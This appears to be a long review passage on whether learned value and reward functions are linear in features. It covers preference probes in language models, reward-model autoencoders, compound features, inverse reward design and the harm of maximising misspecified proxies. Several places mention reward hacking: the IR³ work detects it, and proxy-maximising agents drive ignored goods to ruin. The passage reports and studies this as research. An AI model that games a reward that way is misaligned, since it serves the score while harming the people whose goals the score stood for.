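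Sometimes there isn't even a consistent V. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied language models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, they should be indifferent to paying £10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers weren't consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully, a problem that better features wouldn't solve.

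A linear probe is a stricter test than fitting utilities because it must use the same weights for every outcome, including ones it hasn't seen. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted the probes to 4,000 of the tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The predicted utilities correlated with the fitted ones at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when the probes were tested on a topic left out of training.

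Such a probe might only have learned which topics a model likes. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained other probes on the output of a separate network that encodes what a text is about. These probes predicted the utilities less well. The researchers also added the original probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the size and sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This experiment gives much better evidence than a correlation would that the network uses the probe's direction when it chooses.

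The most relevant result for absorption came from changing Gemma's character. When Gemma had its default character, the probe scored harmful responses 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average, but when a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. Harmfulness and character therefore interact strongly enough to reverse the sign of harmfulness's effect on value. The probe used the same weights both times, so the interaction must already have been present in the activations.

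This is absorption by a trained network, without anyone designing the compound feature, but it is incomplete. Across ordinary and harmful tasks together, the probe's predictions for the evil character correlated at only 0.24 with that character's utilities. Assuming the default character's preferences did worse, with a correlation of −0.15.

The result supports a linear readout of value from activations, but it counts against value being linear in the concepts we would use to describe the situation. It also doesn't show what quantities the readout adds up. The network may already have computed something close to V by the layer the probe reads, in which case a weighted sum can easily recover V.

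### Features that predict the future

Finding that value is linear in a network's features is more interesting when those features serve a purpose other than producing value, such as predicting what happens next. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case in which value would be exactly linear in such predictive features.

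Let z be the list of features of a state and an action. Suppose the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, z·w, and that each feature at the next step is, on average, also a weighted sum of the current ones. Write M for the table of those weights, so the expected next features are zM. The expected reward one step ahead is then (zM)·w, two steps ahead it is (zM²)·w, and so on. With γ as the discount factor, the total is

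V = z·w + γ(zM)·w + γ²(zM²)·w + … = z·(w + γMw + γ²M²w + …)

Value is therefore a weighted sum of z, even if nobody trained the features on value. This is a better reason than absorption alone to expect linear value, since the features have to predict rewards and each other. Small prediction errors cause a bounded error in value, but the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

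The derivation depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Song and colleagues show this with a world whose state is a single number x that never changes. At every step, one action gives a reward of x and the other gives −x. The feature x predicts the next state perfectly, and the reward for each action is linear in x. If the agent always takes the first action, its value is x/(1 − γ), which is also linear in x. But if it takes the better action, its reward is |x| at every step and its value is |x|/(1 − γ). This function has the same value at x = 3 and x = −3 and lower values in between, so no single weight on x can fit it.

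The non-linearity comes from having a choice. Similarly, if a flat has two possible routes to work, only the better one affects its value. The agent's value becomes linear again if |x| is added to the features, but a network that had learned only to predict the next state would not need to compute |x|. Song and colleagues also prove that if a linear encoder produces the features, and weighted sums of those features predict the next observations and the reward, then the value function under a given policy is exactly linear in the features. They found that this doesn't hold for non-linear encoders, such as deep networks, without further conditions.

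Fujimoto and colleagues face a related problem because the next features depend on the agent's next action, so the training target changes whenever the agent's policy does. Their practical system, MR.Q, therefore predicts only the features of the next state. They can then no longer assume that value is linear in z, so they put a non-linear network on top of the features. MR.Q was competitive with specialised systems across 118 environments using the same settings. This suggests that features trained to make value nearly linear are useful, but since MR.Q's readout is non-linear, the result can't show that a linear one would have been enough.

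### One score or many

A network that learns only from a value may keep very few features. Vakalis tested this with images generated from four hidden variables and a more conspicuous distraction. The network learned to reconstruct the images and to predict a target from part of its internal state. When the target was one weighted sum of the four variables, linear probes recovered the sum with an R² of 0.49 and the four variables with an R² of 0.10. When all four variables were targets, the R² for the four variables rose to 0.77.

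Vakalis then varied the number of independent weighted sums that the network had to predict, from one to four. Each time, the number of directions that appeared in the network's state equalled the number of sums. Giving a single target more influence in training didn't add a second direction. The pattern was the same when the targets went through the part of the network that predicts value.

The number of independent predictions in the training objective limits what a network represents. Vakalis calls it misleading to describe this as the dimension of the objective, because the quantity a network minimises is always a single number. The limit applies only to information that other training signals leave out. When the four variables were visible in every image, learning to reconstruct the images was enough to produce all four. The limit also assumes targets that are linear in the hidden variables,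 because one non-linear reward can depend on several directions at once.

In the linear case, a network trained on one score can learn almost no features besides that score. A linear readout of value would then be accurate, but it would again be using V as its own feature.

Learning from several people gives a network more independent scores to predict. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, note that if 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a single reward model has to disappoint many of them. They instead give each person h their own weights on a shared list of features:

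V_h(x) = W_h·F(x)

A network learns F from many people's choices between pairs of responses. For a new person, F stays fixed and only W_h has to be learned.

Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the model may turn into a separate reward model for each person. In their main comparison, they used 32 features and tested the model on 500 people whose choices they had not used to learn F.

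These people were simulated, and each one either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response that the researchers had defined, such as its length and its number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. After ten choices from a new person, it correctly predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Two large language models given the same ten examples did no better than chance.

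Barreto and colleagues also tried learning the features without distinguishing between people, then fitting new weights for each person. This worked no better than giving everyone the same reward model. We would expect this from Vakalis's experiments, since training on a pooled score does little to make the network separate the properties that people disagree about.

Models that adapted to each person non-linearly did poorly, probably because ten choices were too few to fit them. But the simulated people scored responses by a weighted sum, so a linear model already had the right form, and the comparison doesn't show whether real people's preferences are linear. The researchers also tested their method on existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and it matched or beat the simpler methods in most cases. These reward models are closer to real preferences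 because they were trained on human choices, but each one averages over many people, which may have hidden the interactions in any one person's preferences.

### Breaking a reward into readable features

Learned features usually have no names, so a weight on one of them is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are a popular remedy. These are networks that rewrite a list of activations h as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning:

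h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is its direction in the activations. If the reward is w·h, it is approximately (w·d₁)f₁ + (w·d₂)f₂ + …, so feature i contributes (w·dᵢ)fᵢ. *IR³* (2026) uses these contributions to look for reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. It trains the autoencoder to be especially accurate along w, so that the contributions add up to nearly w·h.

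Such a breakdown exists for any reward model with a linear last layer, so it isn't evidence that the model adds up concepts. It is informative only if the labels describe the features accurately.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their system, SARM, has 16 features for each activation in a middle layer of Llama 3, and at most about 0.3% of them are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. When the researchers adjusted the weights on some safety-related features, the scores of the targeted responses shifted as expected, while other scores hardly changed. *SAFER* (2025) also identifies safety-related features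 in a reward model and uses them to find training examples to corrupt or remove.

The features in SARM are only partly independent of the reward. The autoencoder was trained on general text and then frozen, but the layers beneath it continued to train on people's choices. Those layers could change what activates a feature so that the weighted sum fits those choices better. The limit on the number of active features can also make features interact, because a strong feature can displace a weaker one and remove its contribution to the sum.

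Feature labels can also be wrong. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's reasoning, using passages that had earned high or low rewards. A small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups well, but these features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, so labeling them "good reasoning" would have been misleading. The final answer was in a box in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones. Length, whether the reasoning block was finished and whether the answer was boxed were enough to rank a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one 70% of the time. An ordinary autoencoder trained without the reward had no features that separated the groups.

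Researchers can test whether a reward model adds up concepts without relying on its internal features. They can write four versions of a response, with and without a correct answer and with and without an apology, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Suppose the scores are 0 for neither, 1 for the apology alone, 4 for the correct answer alone and 3 for both. The weight on the combination is then 3 − 1 − 4 + 0 = −2, because an apology raises the score of a wrong answer by 1 but lowers the score of a correct one by 1. In Bradley–Terry training, score differences correspond to probabilities of choice, so the interaction isn't merely a result of the scale. Unlike a person, the model also gives the same score each time, so researchers can practically repeat the test with thousands of responses and many pairs of concepts.

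## Will the compound features be present and correctly weighted after learning?

Every value function can be written as a linear function of some set of features, but an animal, a person or a program still has to learn the right compound features and weights from a limited number of examples. There may be too few examples to determine a weight, or none of them may be relevant to it. The learner may also have a fixed list of features that omits the combination that matters.

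### A million possible combinations

Twenty yes/no features give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 non-empty combinations of all sizes. One weight for each combination, plus a constant, makes 1,048,576 weights, as many as there are possible situations. If the weights can take any values, then seeing the value of one situation gives no information about any other, because each possible table of values has a set of weights that fits it. So the learner has to see the value of every situation, just as it would with one feature per situation.

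Errors in the examples make large combinations even harder to learn. The weight on a pair of features is calculated by adding and subtracting four values, and the weight on a group of ten combines 1,024. If each value has an independent error of typical size s, the error is 2s for the pair's weight and 32s for the group's. The learner would need 256 times as many examples of each situation to estimate the group's weight as precisely as the pair's.

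Learners avoid this problem by assuming that most weights are zero, which is called sparsity. If no group of more than two features matters, only 211 weights remain. A learner can also assume that only a few weights matter without knowing which. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) analyses a simple case in which the answer depends on exactly one of n independent features. A learner that searches for that feature directly needs a number of examples that grows like log n. A learner that fits weights to a list of features fixed in advance, with or without a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, needs a number proportional to n, however well the list is chosen.

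This difference is large when n is a million. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 20 examples are enough to find the right one. But the learner still has to search through the candidates, so sparsity reduces the number of examples needed without reducing the computation.

Another common assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar values. It lets a learner use the value of a 60 m² flat to estimate the value of a 61 m² one. It works badly when a small change reverses the value, such as losing one shoe of a pair or adding "not" to a sentence.

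### A weight the examples leave open

More data doesn't help if it is all of the wrong kind. Suppose a learner sees A alone with a value of 1, B alone with a value of 1, and neither with a value of 0, but never sees A and B together. Let a and b be 1 when A and B are present and 0 otherwise. With the compound feature on the list, the value function is

V = c + w_A·a + w_B·b + w_AB·ab

Fitting the examples requires c = 0, w_A = 1 and w_B = 1. The product ab is 0 in all of them, so w_AB could be any number, and so could the value of having both, which is 2 + w_AB. More examples of the same three kinds would not narrow down either value.

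A learner biased toward small weights sets w_AB to 0 and predicts 2 for A and B together. If A and B are two sleeping pills that each help alone but are useless together, the true value is 0 and the correct weight is −2. The compound feature was available, but nothing in training required it to have a nonzero weight.

The prediction of 2 also depends on how the features are coded. Suppose a and b are −1 instead of 0 when A and B are absent. Then V = 1 + ½a + ½b fits all three examples and predicts 2 for both together, but V = ½ − ½ab also fits them and predicts 0. Counting the constant, the squared weights add up to 1.5 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second. A learner that minimises this sum will now predict 0, which happens to be right for the pills.

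Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study which answer neural networks settle on in such cases. In their example, a network has to learn the majority vote of three people, each of whom votes 1 or −1. The first two never both vote −1 in the training data. The majority is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

A different formula gives the same answers on all the training data:

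½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

The second formula multiplies at most two votes together, instead of three. Abbe and colleagues find that training tends to lead to the formula that relies least on products of many inputs, which here is the second one. If the first two people vote −1 and the third votes 1, this formula gives 1, although the majority is −1.

They prove this happens in three simple kinds of model and observe it in experiments with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But very large training steps and some other network designs give more weight to large products, and the effect can weaken when the answer depends on many inputs.

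In the extreme case, a feature never varies in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the formula relying least on large products never includes such a feature. For example, if every flat in the training data has a lift, this formula will value a sixth-floor flat the same with or without a lift.

Preferring small combinations is a reasonable default, because many things are worth roughly the sum of their parts. But accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show whether the default is right for new combinations. In the pill example, the learner fits every training case perfectly whether the two pills together are worth 2, 0 or −50.

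### Fixed features and learned features

A designer could give the learner a manageable list of fixed features and hope that their weighted sums come close to any value function that might arise. Parity functions are a hard test of this. A parity function is the product of a chosen group of features, each coded as 1 or −1, so it equals 1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 if an odd number are. Each parity function is exactly linear in one compound feature, its own product, so absorbing it is trivial for anyone who knows which features to multiply.

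If the designer doesn't know the group, the fixed list must be very long. Kamath and colleagues consider all 2ⁿ parity functions of n features, with every situation equally likely. They measure error as half the average squared difference, so guessing 0 every time has an error of ½. To keep the error at or below ε for every parity function, a fixed list needs at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ features. With n = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 839,000 features.

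Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated, so we can picture them as 2ⁿ arrows of length 1, each at right angles to all the others. The weighted sums of d features fill a space of at most d dimensions. If p is the squared length of an arrow's projection onto that space, the best weighted sum for that parity function has an error of ½(1 − p). The values of p for all the arrows add up to at most d, so their average is at most d/2ⁿ and the average error is at least ½(1 − d/2ⁿ). An average error of at most ε therefore requires d to be at least (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ. The limit also holds for random features, because the argument applies to every list that could be drawn.

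Functions that look much more like ordinary preferences can also be hard to approximate with fixed features. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) consider a single unit of the common type described earlier, max(0, w·x + b), where x is a list of d numbers. A buyer might value flats this way if every flat below some overall standard is worth 0 and value rises steadily above it. Yehudai and Shamir show that if the features are drawn at random without knowledge of w and b, a weighted sum can need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights, as d grows, to approximate this unit. Kamath and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that large weights can't make up for too few features.

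The hard cases in these proofs have large w, so the unit responds very steeply to changes in x. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that networks whose early layers barely change from their random starting values can learn smoother functions, such as sums of products of a few features, although the network size the proof requires grows rapidly with the number of features in each product. Random features may therefore be good enough for interactions between two or three things.

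A network that adjusts its own features can do better, since it needs only one unit of the right kind. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves this for parity functions, where the answer is the product of a small group of k inputs and k is odd. In half of the training examples, every input is random. In the other half, the inputs in the group are either all 1 or all −1. Because k is odd, the product in those examples equals the shared value, so each input in the group predicts the answer by itself.

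These examples reveal which inputs matter. The first training step mainly strengthens the network's connections to the inputs in the group, and later steps combine those inputs into the parity function. The network's size needs to grow only polynomially with k. On the same examples, a fixed list of N features with values between −1 and 1 has an error of at least ½ − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2) on some group, where B limits the overall size of the weights. For each input added to the group, √N·B has to double to keep this bound the same.

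Without such hints, training can fail even when the network could represent the answer. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a network with a single hidden layer, trained by a standard method with some added noise, learns nothing useful about any parity function above a minimum size. Earlier results showed only that every such method must fail on some parity function, so a particular one, such as the product of all the inputs, might still have been easy to learn.

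Parity functions are unusually hard to learn because no smaller group of the features gives any clue to the answer. Most human preferences probably aren't like this. Someone who has seen all four combinations of left and right shoes equally often will notice that situations with a left shoe are better on average. In negative patterning, if trials with neither cue are included, each cue makes no difference on average. A network is more likely to find the compound feature for the shoes than the one for negative patterning, because it can first learn that each shoe matters and then correct the remaining error.

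The known limits are also weaker for predicting choices than for estimating amounts. Kamath and colleagues could not prove a similar bound for a learner that only has to get the sign right, such as whether something is good or bad. They show that proving one would settle a long-standing problem about the size of certain logical circuits. A fixed list of features could therefore estimate poorly how much someone values things but still predict adequately which things they accept.

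### Noticing that a feature is missing

Inverse reinforcement learning often starts with a hand-written list of features. Arora and Doshi's survey covers two extensions that keep the list but don't restrict the reward to a weighted sum of its features. Boosting repeatedly adds a simple function of the existing features to correct the model's current errors. A Gaussian process estimates each situation's reward from examples with similar features, on the assumption that their rewards are similar too. Both methods can represent interactions between the listed features, but they can't recover something the list doesn't record, such as whether a flat is noisy.

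A program may be able to detect a missing feature from the behaviour of the person teaching it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its only features are the height of the cup and the speed of the arm. A person keeps pushing the arm sideways, away from a laptop. No weighting of height and speed explains those pushes, but a robot that assumes some weighting must be right will adjust its weights anyway, and might infer that the person wants it to move more slowly.

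Methods that track uncertainty usually compare the available hypotheses only with one another, which doesn't reveal when all of them are wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot also estimates how well its best hypothesis explains a person's demonstration or correction, and uses this confidence to decide how much to learn from it. The paper tests the method on an arm with seven joints. A poor fit doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since the person may have pushed clumsily. Several pushes in the same unexplained direction would be better evidence.

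Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) it asks the person for "feature traces", which are sequences of states along which the feature steadily decreases, by default from about 1 to about 0. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person could start with the arm directly above it and move the arm away. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that Bobu and colleagues learn the feature with a Bradley–Terry model, which compares pairs of states on the trace. The earlier state in each pair should have more of the feature.

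The traces don't show how much the person cares about the laptop, so the robot still has to learn a weight from corrections or other feedback. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where the person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. It reports that learning features one at a time can reduce the data needed to learn the reward and help it generalise better.

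This approach helps answer the worry that anyone can invent a feature to fit an awkward choice. The person demonstrates the feature separately from the choices it has to explain, so the robot can check whether a single weight on it accounts for later corrections. But the method assumes that the person knows what they were correcting. This is plausible for closeness to a laptop, but less so for a compound such as "close to the laptop while the cup is full", which the person may notice only after the robot has learned to avoid the laptop even when the cup is empty. Demonstrating all 190 pairs of 20 features would be impractical, so the robot has to learn from its mistakes which pairs to ask about.

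### Planning around an unknown weight

Mistakes are a bad way to discover some features. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers an agent that has to act before anyone has told it about such a feature. A designer writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the agent then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. The designer never thought about lava and the training map has none, so lava's weight is as undetermined as w_AB was in the pill example. An agent that sets the weight to 0 will walk across the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

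Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the method's assumptions: the written reward is a weighted sum of features, and the designer is likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The agent uses the chosen weights to infer a probability for each possible true reward. If lava made no difference in training, for example, rewards that heavily penalise it explain the designer's choice just as well as rewards that ignore it. The agent therefore keeps both possibilities open and avoids routes that would be very bad under some of the plausible rewards.

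In experiments, this agent avoided lava even when no feature marked lava and it had to rely on raw observations of the terrain. It did worse when it received the outputs of a terrain classifier. Those outputs are a non-linear function of the observations, and the agent then had to work out both a suitable linear reward and how uncertain to be about it. So even when a method is designed for missing features, its performance depends on which features the agent gets.

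The same caution would protect someone from taking both sleeping pills, but it would also rule out many good things. With 20 yes/no features, 10,000 different examples cover less than 1% of the possible situations, so an agent that avoided every combination it hadn't seen could hardly do anything. It has to assume that most unseen interactions are weak, and it can't learn this from the examples because they don't show how strong those interactions are.

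Designers can reduce the uncertainty by providing more varied evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the program looks for a true reward that explains all of them. This is easier for the designer than finding one reward that works everywhere. It also helps settle an undetermined weight on a compound feature, provided one of the environments contains that combination of features.

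### Which features agents come to value

The agents in most experiments lack this caution, and their training sets the weights that were left open in a way that nobody chose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the outcome. They trained agents to find an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes that the agents saw as images. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

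An agent that has only looked for red crosses could value redness, crosses or only the combination. In a linear model, its training constrains the total value of a red cross but not how that total divides between the features. To find out how the agents divided it, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They ran 100 trials of each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had new shapes.

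Twelve agents trained on a single object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. These 108 agents mostly had consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' training did not require this consistency.

Some features had much more influence than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how easily the network learned each feature.

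The order of training mattered too. Agents kept valuing features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and hardly learned to value the second object's new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. This resembles blocking in conditioning experiments.

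Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, without looking inside the network. The value of an object is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The method simulates training by adjusting these values in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its training object. If there is only one object in the maze and training runs to completion, the value v_f of each feature f changes by

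Δv_f = K(f, g) × (1/τ − V(g)) / K(g, g)

Here g is the training object, V(g) is its value beforehand, and 1/τ is the value at which learning stops. K measures similarity, and K(f, g) is the sum of feature f's similarities to the object's colour and shape. A feature's similarity to itself acts as its learning rate, which is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Similarity between different features allows training on one to change the value of another. All the object's features share the error in brackets, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Brown and Young name as an inspiration.

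We can illustrate this with their fitted numbers, starting all the values at 0 for simplicity. Learning stops at 1/0.698, or about 1.43. Training on red crosses gives a value of about 0.97 to crosses and 0.47 to red. Training on red diamonds gives 0.80 to red and 0.63 to diamonds. If the agent trained on red diamonds then trains on red crosses, crosses end at only about 0.36, because red already accounts for much of the target.

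To test the method, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298. They measured the distance between the predicted and observed probabilities of reaching each object or neither.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Average error | Preferred object predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of training | 57 | 0.153 | 87.1% |
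| Compounds of two features, but no similarity between different features | 67 | 0.161 | 85.6% |
| No compounds and no similarity between different features | 12 | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Using only the last stage of training | 57 | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0.368 | – |

The method also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When its numbers were fitted only to agents that trained on one object, its error for agents that trained on two was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. But the 87.7% in the table overstates how well the method does on close choices. When Brown and Young left out the trials in which the agent reached neither object and recalculated the rates, the figure fell to 79.0%. Leaving out those trials can't change which object the model ranks higher, so the fall presumably comes from the extra pairs that were included because they no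 longer counted as near-ties.

The linear model did better than the model with compounds, but this isn't a fair test of whether compounds matter, because the model with compounds lacked similarities between different features. Adding compounds to the simple model, which also lacked these similarities, reduced the error from 0.177 to 0.161. When Brown and Young considered only trials in which the agent reached an object, adding compounds slightly increased the error, from 0.082 to 0.086, but the model predicted the preferred object more often.

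Models fitted directly to each agent's choices, without using its training to predict them, give a better indication. The best weighted sum of colour and shape had an error of 0.125, and giving each object its own score reduced this to 0.092. The weighted sum achieved about 88% of the separate scores' improvement over equal probabilities. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because the model with separate scores had more than twice as many parameters. These agents' values were close to linear in colour and shape, but probably not exactly linear.

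The task made this result likely. Each object combined one colour and one shape, and an agent never had to tell a goal from more than one other object at a time, so a weighted sum was always enough to earn the full reward. For example, an agent looking for red crosses in a maze that also held red diamonds needed only to value crosses. A harder test would reward red crosses and blue diamonds, but not red diamonds or blue crosses, with all four in the same maze. The rewarded and unrewarded groups would then contain the same colours and shapes, so an agent could succeed only by learning a compound feature.

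Brown and Young also note that they used one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. The image-processing networks they chose are known to rely on shape more than colour, so other networks might divide the value differently. Researchers would have to measure the learning rates again for each type of network, and would need to list the features before the method could assign them rates.

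## What goes wrong when a linear value function is maximised or applied to uncertain outcomes?

A weighted sum can score every option a person has met so far almost perfectly and still lead to a terrible choice when a program searches all possible options for the highest score. It can also mislead when outcomes are uncertain, because it ignores whether good things tend to occur together. An example with two goods shows both problems.

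### Dividing ten units between two goods

Suppose an expedition has ten units of cargo space to divide between food, a, and fuel, b, so a + b = 10. The true value of a division is √(ab), which is high only if the expedition has a reasonable amount of both. The best division is five units of each, with a value of 5. Ten units of food or fuel alone are worth 0.

A program learns a linear value function from experience close to (6, 4), where the true value is √24, or about 4.90. At that point, value rises by about 0.41 per extra unit of food and 0.61 per extra unit of fuel. Using these rates as weights gives a score of 0.41 × 6 + 0.61 × 4 = 4.90, which matches the true value.

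The program then looks for the division with the highest score. Swapping one unit of food for one of fuel adds 0.20 to the score however little food is left, so the program chooses (0, 10). The score there is 6.12, but the true value is 0.

| Division | True value | Weighted sum of a and b | Weighted sum of √a and √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| (5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.05 |
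| (4, 6) | 4.90 | 5.31 | 5.10 |
| (2, 8) | 4.00 | 5.72 | 4.86 |
| (0, 10) | 0.00 | 6.12 | 2.85 |

The weighted sum of a and b is 2% too high at (5, 5), so it would look accurate in a few tests near the starting point. But its error grows with distance from that point, and maximising the score leads to the division where the error is largest. Learning the weights at the best division, (5, 5), doesn't help either. Both weights are then 0.5, so every division scores 5 and maximising the score can't identify the best one.

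Weighted sums typically lead to extreme choices like this. When the limits on what is possible are also linear, some corner of the possible range always has the highest score. With fifty goods and one budget, the program can get the highest score by spending everything on the good with the most weight per unit of cost. With a second limit, such as one on total mass, it can get the highest score with at most two goods. Designers often cap each good to prevent such extreme choices. If the expedition can carry at most seven units of either good, the program chooses (3, 7), worth 4.58. That is a decent result, but it depends on the cap, and with a cap of nine the program would choose (1, 9).

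A linear value function can fit well overall and still fail to identify the best option. For the buyer who values flats at area times daylight, each rated from 1 to 5, the best weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in value. If this buyer must choose among flats whose two ratings add up to 6, more area means less daylight. The weighted sum then gives every flat 9 points, although their true values range from 5 to 9. The sum predicted well because some flats were better than others in both respects, and fixing the total rules out those comparisons.

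A single wrong weight can cause a large loss. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can visit a terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, or it can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal one. If the reward function mistakenly assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal, an agent that maximises average reward stays there forever. A linear reward with one feature per state could represent the true reward exactly, so the loss doesn't come from a missing interaction between features.

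### Transforming each good separately

A designer who knows that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before can use √a and √b as features. Matching the true slopes at (6, 4) requires weights of 2 and 2.45, and a constant of −4.90 makes the score correct there too. The program now chooses (4, 6), which is worth 4.90, only 2% less than the best division.

These features capture diminishing returns but not the interaction between food and fuel, since extra fuel adds the same amount to the score whether or not there is any food. Leaving out the interaction matters little, because diminishing returns are enough to keep the program away from the corners.

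However, the program gained nothing by searching, since (6, 4) was also worth 4.90. Whenever it learns its weights at (p, q), it chooses the mirror image, (q, p), which has the same true value. For example, it would move from (9, 1) to (1, 9), and both are worth 3. The result above is close to the best only because the program learned its weights near the best division.

The loss also grows if circumstances change. Suppose a unit of food now takes up four times as much space, so the constraint becomes 4a + b = 10. The best choice is then (1.25, 5), worth 2.5. With the weights from (6, 4), the program chooses about (0.36, 8.57), worth 1.75, which is 30% less.

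This method fails for some interactions. If a and b are the numbers of left and right shoes, value is the smaller of the two. At (6, 4) an extra left shoe adds no value, so its weight is 0, and the program buys ten right shoes whatever curve the designer applies to each kind. Diminishing returns also favour mixtures, so the method would favour combining two drugs that each help alone but are dangerous together.

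Logarithms do better than square roots in the expedition example. To match the slopes at (6, 4), log a and log b both need a weight of 2.45, so the program chooses (5, 5). The program also makes the best choice when food takes up more space. As with area times daylight, the true value is a product, so a sum of logarithms ranks all the divisions correctly, but a correct ranking isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain.

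### When the value function omits a good

In the expedition example, the program's value function includes both goods and gives each a positive weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different fault, in which a robot's value function leaves out some of the things a person cares about.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and the person's utility rises with each attribute. A constraint function that also rises with each attribute limits which states are possible, so eventually the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot maximises a proxy for the person's utility. This proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. It can be a weighted sum, but it doesn't have to be.

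Their main theorem gives the condition under which this can make utility arbitrarily low. For every utility level u, the set of possible states that are at least that good, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an ignored attribute has a low enough minimum. If the set isn't compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy doesn't lead to this result.

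For example, let the true value be (1 − e⁻ᵃ) + (1 − e⁻ᵇ), with a + b at most 10, and let the robot count only a. Here a could be a factory's output and b the health of a river, with negative numbers for pollution. The best choice is (a, b) = (5, 5), worth 1.99. If b can't go below 0, the robot chooses (10, 0), worth 1. If b can fall to −3, it chooses (13, −3), worth about −18, and if b can fall to −5, it chooses (15, −5), worth about −146.

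This true value has no interactions at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition holds whenever three things are true:

- utility and the constraint are both sums of separate contributions from the attributes
- more of any attribute always uses up the constraint at some minimum rate
- the utility gained per unit of the constraint never rises as an attribute increases, and tends to 0

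The condition fails if the true value is a + b and the limit is a + b ≤ 10. Trading b for a then leaves the true value unchanged, so a robot that counts only a can keep making this trade without doing harm.

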